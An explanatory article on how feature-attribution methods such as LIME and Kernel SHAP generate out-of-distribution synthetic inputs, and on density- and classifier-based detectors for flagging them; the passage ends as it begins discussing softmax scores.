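# Out-of-distribution detection for synthetic data and the reliability of attribution methods

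## What inputs do attribution methods generate, and when is one outside the training data?

A machine-learning model turns a list of input values, called features, into a prediction. A feature-attribution method explains a prediction, or the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, by giving each feature an attribution score, a number for how much that feature contributed. Many popular methods need no access to the model's internals. They run the model on synthetic inputs, usually altered copies of real ones, and compute the scores from its outputs. A synthetic input may resemble nothing in the model's training or test data, in which case it is out-of-distribution (OOD). How often this happens depends on how the method builds its inputs and how one defines "outside the data".

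### One prediction and its scores

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model estimates the probability that a person earns more than $50,000 a year from two entries in a census record, marital status and relationship (the person's role in the household). Only two combinations of these entries occur in the training data, but the model returns an output for any combination.

| Marital status | Relationship | Share of training records | Model output |
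|---|---|---|---|
| married | husband | 50% | 0.45 |
| never married | not in family | 50% | 0.05 |
| married | not in family | 0% | 0.35 |
| never married | husband | 0% | 0.10 |

The average output over the training data is 0.25. For a never-married person who lives outside a family, the output is 0.05, which is 0.20 below average. An additive attribution method divides that −0.20 between the two features, and there is more than one defensible way to do so. In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that all of them make assumptions, and that much of the disagreement between them comes from how each one represents the absence of a feature.

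The last two rows of the table are the problem. Training determined the values 0.45 and 0.05, but 0.35 and 0.10 depend only on how this particular model happens to extrapolate beyond its data.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME explains a complicated model $f$ near one input $x$ by fitting a simple model $g$ to the outputs of $f$ on altered copies of $x$.

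LIME starts by splitting $x$ into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the superpixels of an image (patches of similar neighbouring pixels). A string of ones and zeros, $z'$, marks which components a copy $z$ keeps. For each copy, the algorithm draws at random how many components to keep and which ones, then removes the rest by deleting the words or painting the superpixels grey. An image with greyed-out patches is a masked input, meaning a generated input in which a filler replaces some of the features. LIME then runs $f$ on every copy and weights each output by the copy's closeness to $x$, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. The explanation is the simple model that solves

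$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

$G$ is usually the family of linear models, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by allowing at most $K$ non-zero coefficients. The coefficients of the selected $g$ are the attribution scores.

Tables need a different recipe, since a cell can't simply go missing. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the default software does with numerical features:

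1. It cuts each feature at its training quartiles, which gives four bins.
2. For each new record, and separately for each feature, it picks one of the four bins at random and draws a value inside it from a truncated Gaussian with the mean and spread of the training values in that bin.
3. It marks the feature 1 if the bin matches the bin of $x$, and 0 otherwise.
4. It runs the model on the new records, weights the outputs and fits a linear regression to the ones and zeros.

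According to the LIME package's documentation, the software draws values for categorical features at their training frequencies. For each explanation, it generates 5,000 records for tabular data or 1,000 copies of an image by default.

LIME's software draws each feature independently, so a strong correlation between two features in the training data leaves "no trace" in the generated records, as Garreau and von Luxburg put it. LIME is also less local than its name suggests. The default draws do not cluster around $x$, so only the weights make the fit local. A record that differs from $x$ in $m$ of its $d$ features gets weight $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$. With the documented default width of $\nu = 0.75\sqrt{d}$, even a record that differs from $x$ in every feature gets a weight of about 0.41, compared with 1 for $x$ itself.

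In the census example, LIME draws all four combinations equally often, so half of its queries describe people who do not exist. With the default weights, the fit gives marital status a score of about −0.32 and relationship about −0.07. These scores don't add up to −0.20, and LIME does not require them to.

### Kernel SHAP and the Shapley formula

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) does require it. It borrows a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its players. The players here are the $n$ features, and a coalition $S$ is the set of features that keep their original values. A value function $v(S)$ gives the model's average output for that coalition. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

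$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A Shapley value is therefore the average effect of adding a feature, over every order in which one could add them.

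The formula leaves $v$ open, and somebody has to choose it, because most models cannot run on half a record. Marginal sampling fills in the absent features $\bar S$ from a randomly drawn real record $x'$, without regard to the features that stay:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Conditional sampling fills them in with values that are plausible given the ones that stay:

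$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

In the census example, the coalition that keeps only "never married" has a value of (0.10 + 0.05)/2 = 0.075 under marginal sampling, which draws "husband" half the time. Its value is 0.05 under conditional sampling, which always draws "not in family" because every never-married person in the data is in that category. For the coalition that keeps only "not in family", the two values are 0.20 and 0.05. With these values, the formula gives −0.1625 for marital status and −0.0375 for relationship under marginal sampling, and −0.10 for each under conditional sampling. Both pairs add up to −0.20, and they differ only because marginal sampling uses two model outputs that no training record constrained.

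The impossible record comes from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), which trained a neural network on census data to predict incomes above $50,000. The paper pointed out that marginal sampling can combine "marital status = never married" from one person with "relationship = husband" from another. This produces a spliced input, which joins some feature values of one real example to the remaining values of another. The paper's scores, averaged over the dataset, show the same pattern as the toy numbers. Marital status outranks relationship under marginal sampling, but the two score equally under conditional sampling because they are so tightly correlated.

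People use marginal sampling mostly because it is easy. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined SHAP values through the conditional expectation. To simplify the computation, they offered the option of assuming that the features are independent, which turns the conditional average into the marginal one. When the features are dependent, the two value functions generally differ. Conditional sampling is harder because it needs the distribution of the absent features given every possible coalition. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, note that this distribution can't be read directly from the data when there are many features or continuous ones. To show what marginal sampling does to images, they kept a scattering of pixels from a handwritten digit and filled in the others from random digits,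 which produced pictures that look like static.

Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose algorithm from Lundberg and Lee's paper, avoids working through the sum term by term. It is a weighted linear regression, much like LIME's, on strings of ones and zeros that mark the coalition. For $M$ features, a coalition $z'$ with $|z'|$ members gets weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}.$$

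The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so in practice they become constraints that force the scores to sum to the right total. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. According to the SHAP documentation, the software replaces an absent feature with the values that feature takes in a background dataset supplied by the user, which can be the whole training set, a summary of it or a single row of zeros. By default it evaluates 2,048 coalitions plus two per feature. With 12 features, that is 2,072 of the 4,096 possible coalitions, and with 100 background rows, explaining one prediction takes about 207,000 spliced inputs.

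### Occlusion and permutation importance

Occlusion, the simplest of the four procedures, is used on images. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of a picture with a grey square and recorded how the classifier's output changed. They wanted to know whether a model locates the object or only uses the surroundings. The square moves across the image in fixed steps, left to right and top to bottom, and the drop in output at each position is the score plotted at one point of a heat map. A 100-by-100-pixel image with a 20-pixel square and a 10-pixel step gives 81 masked inputs. The procedure involves no randomness or regression. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) also describes a variant that fills the square with random pixel values, though neither filler looks much like a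 photograph.

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman proposed in 2001 for random forests, scores a feature over a whole dataset instead of for one prediction. The analyst measures the model's average loss (its error) on $N$ records with known answers. Next comes a shuffle of a single column $j$, so that each record receives some other record's value for that feature and keeps everything else. The score is the increase in loss:

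$$\hat\nu_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is record $i$ after the shuffle. Every shuffled record whose value changed is a splice. In the census example, shuffling marital status turns about half of the records into impossible ones.

Shuffling a feature's values to score its importance can create impossible inputs. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, observe that shuffling pregnancy status in a dataset that also records sex means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Shuffling continuous features can also create inputs unlike the training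 data. In one simulation by Hooker and Mentch, two features with a correlation of 0.9 lie along the diagonal of a square. After the shuffle, the points fill the whole square, including two corners where there was hardly any data.

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, consider this a defect. They accept an attribution score as valid only if the explanation rests on the unmodified data, which rules out LIME and the common implementations of SHAP. They concede that those methods could be used to map how a model behaves over the entire input space, but see little practical use for that. They may be underrating it, since a programmer looking for bugs might want to know how the model handles a contradictory input, such as a never-married husband. But for anyone who wants to know why the model treated a real person as it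 did, it matters whether the evidence came from inputs like that person. Judging that requires a definition of "like", and at least three are in use.

### Outside the support

The strictest definition counts an input as outside the training data if it lies outside the support of the data distribution, the smallest closed region that holds all of its probability. The data source cannot produce such an input. In the two-feature census example, "never married, husband" has probability zero and lies outside the support.

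The definition stops being useful with continuous features. Suppose height and arm span, both measured in standard deviations from the mean, follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a correlation of 0.9. A Gaussian density gets very small far from the centre but never reaches zero, so every patch of the plane has positive probability and the support is the whole plane. A test that flags only inputs outside the support would therefore flag nothing, not even a height of three metres or a negative height.

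Real quantities have limits that a Gaussian ignores, but the support is still an awkward test because it includes anything that can happen, however rarely. If clerks miscode one record in ten million as "never married, husband", that combination has positive probability and falls inside the support, although the model has learned nothing about it. A finite dataset also cannot show where the support ends, because a combination missing from the sample may be impossible or only rare.

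### In a region of low density

Practice therefore asks for less: an input counts as outside if it falls where real data are scarce. One way to write this down is a density level set, $\{x : p(x) \ge t\}$, which contains every point where the density $p$ is at least some threshold $t$. But a density value such as 0.003 means little to anybody, so it is more convenient to fix how much of the real data the region should hold. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, call the result the α-support: the subset of the support $\mathcal{S}$ with the smallest volume $V$ that holds a probability of exactly α,

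$$\mathcal{S}^\alpha = \arg\min_{s \subseteq \mathcal{S}} V(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(s) = \alpha.$$

The two definitions give the same region unless the density has a flat stretch exactly at the threshold. The smallest region that contains 95% of the probability is built by adding the densest places first and stopping at 95%.

For height and arm span, the 95% region is a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. A point $(a, b)$ lies inside if $(a^2 - 1.8ab + b^2)/0.19$ is at most 5.99. Someone two standard deviations above average on both measures scores 4.2 and is inside, as is someone two below on both. A splice that combines the height of one with the arm span of the other scores 80, and the density there is lower than at either real person by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁶. The splice is outside the region because of the combination, since each value is fairly ordinary alone. This is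 typical of marginal sampling and shuffling, which is why checking each feature against its own range catches so little.

An analyst can use a region that holds a set fraction α of real inputs as the reference region, the part of input space treated as covered by the training data. This region excludes some real data by design, so at α = 0.95, one real input in twenty lies outside it. Alaa and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution of cat pictures in which orange tabbies and calicos form two separate dense areas. Caracals are the outliers and fall outside the region, even though they are real cats.

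The region also depends on the scale used for each variable. The smallest region for income in dollars generally differs from the smallest region for the logarithm of income, because taking logarithms stretches low incomes and squeezes high ones. Two analysts who use the same data and the same α but different scales can therefore disagree about a borderline record without either being wrong. The true density is also unknown, so analysts have to estimate it from a sample, which introduces further error.

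### Why the convex hull is a poor substitute

One shortcut is to treat an input as outside the training data if it lies outside the data's convex hull. This doesn't require estimating a density. The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains every data point, which in two dimensions is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Under this test, a model would be interpolating on inputs inside the hull and extrapolating on inputs outside it. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces the idea to work from 1994 that used the hull to mark where one can rely on a neural network.

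A convex hull has no holes or dents, so if the data form two clusters, the empty space between them is wrongly counted as inside.

The worse flaw is that new points become more likely to fall outside the hull as the number of features grows. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 1 if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if $N$ stays below it. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its boundary, so nearly every new point lies slightly beyond the earlier ones in some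 direction.

Balestriero and colleagues tested whether real data avoid this by having a simpler structure than a solid ball. They passed images through a trained network that represents each one as 512 numbers, then used a random subset of those numbers to measure how many real test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Dataset | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
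| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With a million training images and only 30 dimensions, the hull test would flag 99% of genuine ImageNet test images as outside the training data. They also found that having data on a thin curve does not help, because the result depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve, and a curve that winds enough can need all the available dimensions.

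A detector that wrongly flags 99% of real held-out inputs (its false-positive rate) cannot distinguish a splice from a photograph. Balestriero and colleagues also concluded that falling outside the hull does not indicate poor performance, since image classifiers do very well on test images that are almost all outside it. That seems right, and it is a reason to drop the hull as a definition. Generated inputs are still a concern, because a real test photograph just outside the hull comes from the same source as the training photographs, while a picture with a grey square across the middle does not.

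### Drawn from a different distribution

A third, looser use of "out-of-distribution" describes a whole batch of inputs. A batch is out-of-distribution in this sense if it comes from a different process than the training data, even if no single input looks unusual.

Shuffling the arm spans in the Gaussian example separates the three meanings. Each column keeps its own bell curve, but the correlation drops from 0.9 to zero. None of the shuffled points is outside the support, because the support is the whole plane. About 46% of them are outside the 95% region, compared with 5% of real points. The batch as a whole is easy to tell from the real data, since a scatter plot of a few dozen points would show a round cloud for the shuffled data and a thin diagonal one for the real data. Two distributions can therefore have the same support and still be very different. Alaa and colleagues make the same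 point about generative models. A model can get a perfect score on the usual support-based measures, which check whether its samples fall within the support of the real data and cover it, even if it puts its probability in the wrong places.

A batch can also be out of distribution even though each input in it is in distribution. A thousand copies of the average person all lie at the densest point of the reference region, so no test of single inputs would flag any of them, but the batch has none of the variation of a real population.

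LIME has failed a batch test of this kind. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) compared LIME's generated instances with training data using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two samples are through the similarities within and between them. The difference was significant, which is unsurprising because the default sampler ignores every correlation in the table. The study concluded that random perturbation is not a reliable way to generate data for LIME, and suggested sampling real training instances near the one to explain. But with thousands of generated records, a two-sample test can detect differences too small to affect any score, and it cannot identify which records are unusual. Counting the fraction of generated inputs that are OOD requires a yes or no for each input, so the reference region is the more useful definition for that purpose.

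## How do density estimates flag a generated input?

Whether a generated input lies inside the reference region depends on the density of the real data, which is unknown. The detectors described here estimate that density, or a proxy for it, from real inputs alone, so an analyst can fit one before generating any splices and reuse it with any attribution method.

### Setting the threshold

Each detector gives an input a score, and somebody has to decide which scores are too unusual to pass. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, choose the fraction α of real data that should pass, then read the cut-off from the scores themselves:

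1. Fit the detector to the training records.
2. Score a separate set of real records that played no part in the fitting.
3. Sort these scores and find the value with a fraction 1 − α of them at or below it.
4. Flag every generated input whose estimated density is lower than that.

With 2,000 held-out records and α = 0.95, the threshold is the 100th-lowest density. Taufiq and colleagues used the 1st percentile in one experiment and, in several others, a region meant to hold 99.9% of the data. The records must be held out because many detectors score their own training data too favourably. A kernel density estimate, for instance, centres a kernel on each training record, which raises the estimated density there. A threshold taken from those inflated scores would be too strict, and the detector would flag more than 5% of new real inputs.

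The quantile fixes the false-positive rate at about 5% for any detector, even one that assigns random scores, so this rate doesn't indicate how many generated inputs the detector catches. The actual rate varies with the sample of held-out real records. It will usually fall between 4% and 6% with 2,000 records, and between 2% and 10% with 100.

### Kernel density estimation

A kernel density estimate puts a small bump on every training record and adds up the bumps. With Gaussian bumps of width $h$, the estimate for $n$ records and $d$ features is

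$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n\,(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The main parameter to tune is the width $h$, called the bandwidth. If it is too small, genuine new records fall into the gaps between bumps, and if it is too large, the estimate spreads probability into regions with no data.

In the earlier example, height and arm span have a correlation of 0.9, and the splice is one standard deviation above average in height and one below in arm span. Its score of 20 is well over the limit of 5.99, so it lies far outside the true 95% region. Scott's rule, a common default, sets the bandwidth $h$ to the standard deviation times $n^{-1/(d+4)}$, which gives 0.32 for 1,000 records. The detector flags the splice at that bandwidth, but misses it at a bandwidth of 1 because the smoothing spreads density into the corners of the plot.

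The method suits continuous tables with few features. According to Taufiq and colleagues, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ for $n$ data points and $d$ features. Halving the error therefore takes about 2.8 times as much data with two features, 64 times with 20, and 67 million times with 100. That rules out raw images and long time series. Masked time series still need checking, however. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* that they often fall outside the data distribution.

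Scoring is also slow because each score uses every training record. Checking the 207,000 splices behind one Kernel SHAP explanation against 50,000 records takes about ten billion kernel evaluations. Li and Ting describe a faster method that replaces the kernel with an approximation whose average over the data has to be computed only once. Another algorithm, tKDC, determines whether an input's density is above or below the threshold without computing the exact density.

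### Distances to neighbours

The distance from an input to its $k$-th nearest training record is short where data are dense and long where they are sparse, so it can serve as a score without a density formula. The analyst has to choose $k$ and the scale of each feature. A single distance threshold works poorly when one part of the data is much denser than another.

Local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, corrects for this by comparing an input's surroundings with those of its neighbours:

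$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}(x)}.$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest training records, and $\mathrm{lrd}$, the local reachability density, is one divided by a point's average distance to its own $k$ neighbours. To reduce noise, the method rounds very short distances up to the distance between the neighbour and its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. A value near 1 means the input's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours' surroundings.

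Suppose records in one cluster are about 0.1 apart and records in another are about 1 apart. An input 0.5 away from the tight cluster gets a LOF of about 5, while an ordinary member of the loose cluster gets about 1. Distance alone would wrongly rank the ordinary member as more unusual. LOF works best on numerical tables with a moderate number of rows and columns, because distances between points become more similar as the number of features grows.

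### Isolation forests and one-class SVMs

An isolation forest detects unusual records by how easily random cuts separate them from the rest. Each tree is built from a random subsample, commonly of 256 records, by repeatedly cutting a random feature at a random value. The cutting stops when a record is alone or after eight cuts. If an input's average path through the trees has length $\bar h(x)$, its score is $2^{-\bar h(x)/c}$, where $c$ is about 10.2 for samples of 256. A score close to 1 means that the input takes few cuts to isolate.

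The method is fast, needs no feature scaling and has few settings to tune besides the number of trees and the subsample size. It suits large tables, but it is weak at detecting splices. If a splice is unusual only in the combination of two of its 50 features, both features appear on its path in only about 2% of the trees. In the other trees, it looks much like any real record.

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the data directly. It computes

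$$g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \kappa(x_i, x) - \rho$$

and flags the input if $g(x)$ is negative. The kernel $\kappa$ measures similarity, usually with a Gaussian bump, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $\rho$. Most weights end up at zero, which leaves only the records near the boundary. The analyst chooses the width of the bump and a parameter $\nu$, which caps the fraction of training records left outside. At $\nu = 1$ all the weights are equal and the sum is an ordinary kernel density estimate. With a smaller $\nu$, scoring is much cheaper, but the result depends heavily on the bump width. Training slows down on very large datasets, so the method is mainly for small and medium-sized numerical ones.

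### Flows and variational autoencoders

A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns data into simple noise through a reversible function $f$. Training adjusts $f$ until real inputs come out looking like draws from a standard Gaussian. The density of an input then follows from the change-of-variables formula,

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z\bigl(f(x)\bigr) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

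where $p_z$ is the Gaussian density and the last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$.

For height $a$ and arm span $b$, the flow $z_1 = a$, $z_2 = (b - 0.9a)/\sqrt{0.19}$ is enough. It maps someone two standard deviations above average on both measures to (2, 0.46), an unremarkable point. It maps the splice that pairs this height with an arm span two standard deviations below average to (2, −8.7). The splice's log density is about −41, compared with −3.1 for the real person.

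In practice, flows stack many such steps. A typical step copies half of the features unchanged, then shifts and rescales the other half by amounts that a network computes from the copied half. This keeps the function reversible and the determinant easy to compute. An analyst has to tune the number of steps and the size of the networks, and needs enough data to train them. The flow gives an exact model density for continuous inputs with far more features than a kernel estimate can handle. It can also run in reverse to generate inputs.

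A variational autoencoder (VAE) drops the requirement of reversibility. Its encoder $q(z \mid x)$ compresses an input into a short code $z$, and its decoder $p(x \mid z)$ rebuilds the input. The model's density would require an average over all possible codes, so training maximises a lower bound instead:

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x \mid z)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

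The first term increases with reconstruction accuracy, and the second penalises codes that stray from their prior distribution $p(z)$. Taufiq and colleagues use the bound as the score and recommend VAEs over kernel estimates when there are many features. The main choices are the length of the code, the two networks and the form of $p(x \mid z)$.

Taufiq and colleagues note that the bound is conservative if the model is accurate, because when the bound exceeds a density threshold, the density does too. This holds only if the threshold is set on the density. A threshold set from held-out values of the bound will be lower, and the gap between bound and density can vary between inputs, so the region may include inputs that the exact density would exclude.

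### High density at an empty centre

An input can have a high estimated density and still be unlike anything in the data, even if the estimate is perfect. Suppose 100 features follow independent standard Gaussians. The density is highest at the vector of 100 zeros, where it is $e^{50}$ times the density at a typical record. Yet nearly all records lie at a distance of about 10 from that point, give or take 0.7, because 100 squared values averaging 1 add up to about 100. The chance of a record falling within a distance of 5 is less than one in ten trillion. The density is high in that region, but the volume is so small that the region contains almost no probability.

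The 95% region in this example is a ball of radius about 11.2 centred on the zero vector, so the detector accepts the zero vector by definition, not because of an estimation error. Distance detectors also accept it, because with 10,000 training records its nearest neighbour is about 7.5 away, compared with about 11 for a typical real record.

Masking can raise an input's density, because masked features are often replaced with their means. SHAP's software, for example, accepts a row of zeros as a background, and zero is the mean of every standardised feature. Replacing half of a typical record's 100 features with zeros halves its squared distance from the centre, from 100 to 50, and multiplies its density by about 70 billion. A detector that flags only low densities will rate the masked record as more normal than the original.

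The effect is weaker in tables with few features. With ten independent features, replacing half of them gives a squared distance from the centre of about 5, and 11% of real records are at least that close.

### Foreign images with higher likelihood

Image models produced a similar result. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a leading flow at the time, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then compared its scores on new CIFAR-10 images with those on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The scores are in bits per dimension, and lower scores mean higher likelihood.

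| Glow's training data | New images from the same dataset | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |

Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap in the first row means that the average house number is roughly $2^{3300}$ times as likely under the model as the average CIFAR-10 image. VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that generates images pixel by pixel, also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. Averaging five Glow models did not help. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

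Nalisnick and colleagues traced the likelihood gap to variance. SVHN pixels have roughly the same means as CIFAR-10 pixels but vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, closer to the high-density centre. They approximated the difference in average log-likelihood by its second-order terms, which depend on the model's curvature and the difference in variance. For flows that stretch space equally everywhere, the approximation gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever the parameter values. Single-colour images had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension, and shifting an image's pixels towards mid-grey raised its likelihood.

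LIME's grey patches shift the likelihood in the same direction. The experiment greyed whole images and did not test patches with sharp edges, but it gives good reason to distrust a likelihood threshold on masked photographs.

### Explanations and repairs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed to flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Their test compares the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of $M$ inputs with the model's entropy $H$, estimated from the training data, and flags the batch if

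$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right| > \epsilon.$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ comes from resampling batches of held-out data. For a single input from the 100-dimensional Gaussian, the left-hand side is half the gap between 100 and the squared distance from the centre. With a 5% threshold, the test passes inputs whose squared distance is between roughly 72 and 128. It therefore flags the zero vector and the half-masked record, but passes a record with ten features masked.

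With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and every batch of ten, but only 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. Checking generated inputs one at a time is harder. The test can also fail on larger batches. A PixelCNN trained on images of clothing assigned images of letters such similar likelihoods to the clothing that the test flagged only 1% of letter batches of 25. The choice of statistic is also open to dispute. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the zero vector looks typical if one checks the average of its features instead of its length.

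Others dispute this diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that the models estimate the density badly. Le Lan and Dinh argued that year that even a perfect density can fail, because it changes with the coordinates used to describe the data. Another explanation is that likelihood mostly reflects low-level detail, such as smooth patches, that many image datasets share.

That last view led to methods that remove the shared part. A likelihood ratio divides the model's likelihood by that of a background model, which may be trained on randomly perturbed data. A complexity correction compares the likelihood with the size of the compressed image file, because simple images get high likelihoods and compress well. Likelihood regret briefly retrains the model on each test input and measures how much the input's likelihood improves.

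*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) lists the drawbacks of each method. Many kinds of data have no suitable compression algorithm, regret needs extra optimisation for every input, and the background model for likelihood ratios needs out-of-distribution examples. Regret looks infeasible for an explanation with 207,000 splices. The need for out-of-distribution examples is less of a problem here than usual, because an attribution method can produce as many of its own generated inputs as needed.

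Bomatter and colleagues' test passes an image through a flow and examines the resulting noise vector. For a real image, the vector's 3,072 numbers should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. One statistic compares the sorted numbers with that Gaussian, and another checks for patterns along the sequence. The test uses whichever result is more unusual relative to held-out real images. A vector of zeros would fail. The test beat plain likelihood and the typicality test across image datasets. With a poorly trained flow, it misses more out-of-distribution inputs, but its false-positive rate doesn't rise. A row from a 12-column table, however, would give the test only 12 numbers, in an arbitrary order.

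No repair has become standard. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) adjusts entropy using similarity measured by a pretrained encoder. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes earlier repairs for reducing a model to one or a few summary numbers. Its method keeps more of the model's internal responses but evaluates whole batches, so it can't identify individual splices.

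### Ordinary tables

Density estimates look more promising for tabular data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared a simple flow with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. They trained on half of the normal records and tested on the other half plus all the anomalies. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random anomaly as stranger than a random normal record, which is 0.5 for guessing.

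| Detector | Mean AUROC | Average rank among 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 0.86 | 3.7 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.82 | 6.1 |
| Isolation forest | 0.80 | 6.2 |
| One-class SVM | 0.66 | 10.3 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the flow's success to the data having fewer features than image data (under 100 in most of the datasets) and to those features being less correlated than neighbouring pixels. They count a likelihood failure only if most rival detectors do better, and by a clear margin. On the yeast dataset the flow scored below 0.5, but so did most of its rivals, so the result did not count as a failure. This criterion is lenient, because knowing that other detectors also fail does not help an analyst who needs to flag splices.

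The ranking is a reasonable guide to a first choice, with two reservations. Each method used the settings that gave the best average AUROC across the datasets, and finding those settings requires labelled anomalies that an analyst may not have. The tests also used records labelled as abnormal in existing datasets rather than splices, which can be inconsistent in only one pair of columns.

### Mixing categories and numbers

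These methods are harder to apply to categorical data. Distances need a rule for how far "husband" is from "not in family". The usual approach is to give each category its own column of ones and zeros, but standardising a column that is 1 in only 1% of records puts 0 and 1 ten standard deviations apart. A flow can assign unlimited density to the exact values 0 and 1. Adding a little random noise to the codes prevents this, as Nalisnick and colleagues did with image data. A VAE is the most natural fit because its decoder can output probabilities for categories and a bell curve for each numeric value.

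Kernel estimates can handle both types by multiplying one kernel per column. For a column with two categories, a standard kernel gives a match weight $1 - \lambda$ and a mismatch weight $\lambda$. In the census example, every training record matches the never-married husband on exactly one of the two columns, so with $\lambda = 0.05$ the average weight is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The average for a real combination is 0.4525, only 9.5 times as much.

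If the records also include age, with the same bell curve in both groups, a common age can make up for an impossible pair of categories. A threshold that flags 5% of real records still catches every never-married husband, but one that flags 1% misses about 86% of them while flagging real people for being very old or very young. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.01 fixes this example but penalizes rare, genuine combinations more heavily. A simple extra check is to list every pair of categories in the training data and flag any input with a pair that is not on the list. The analyst should also run this check on the held-out records, because any real record it flags adds to the false-positive rate.

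## Can a trained network or a classifier tell real inputs from generated ones?

A density estimate has to learn what real data look like from scratch. An analyst can instead compute a score from a network already trained for another task, often the model being explained, or train a new classifier to separate real inputs from generated ones.

### Maximum softmax probability

A neural classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ into probabilities:

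$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

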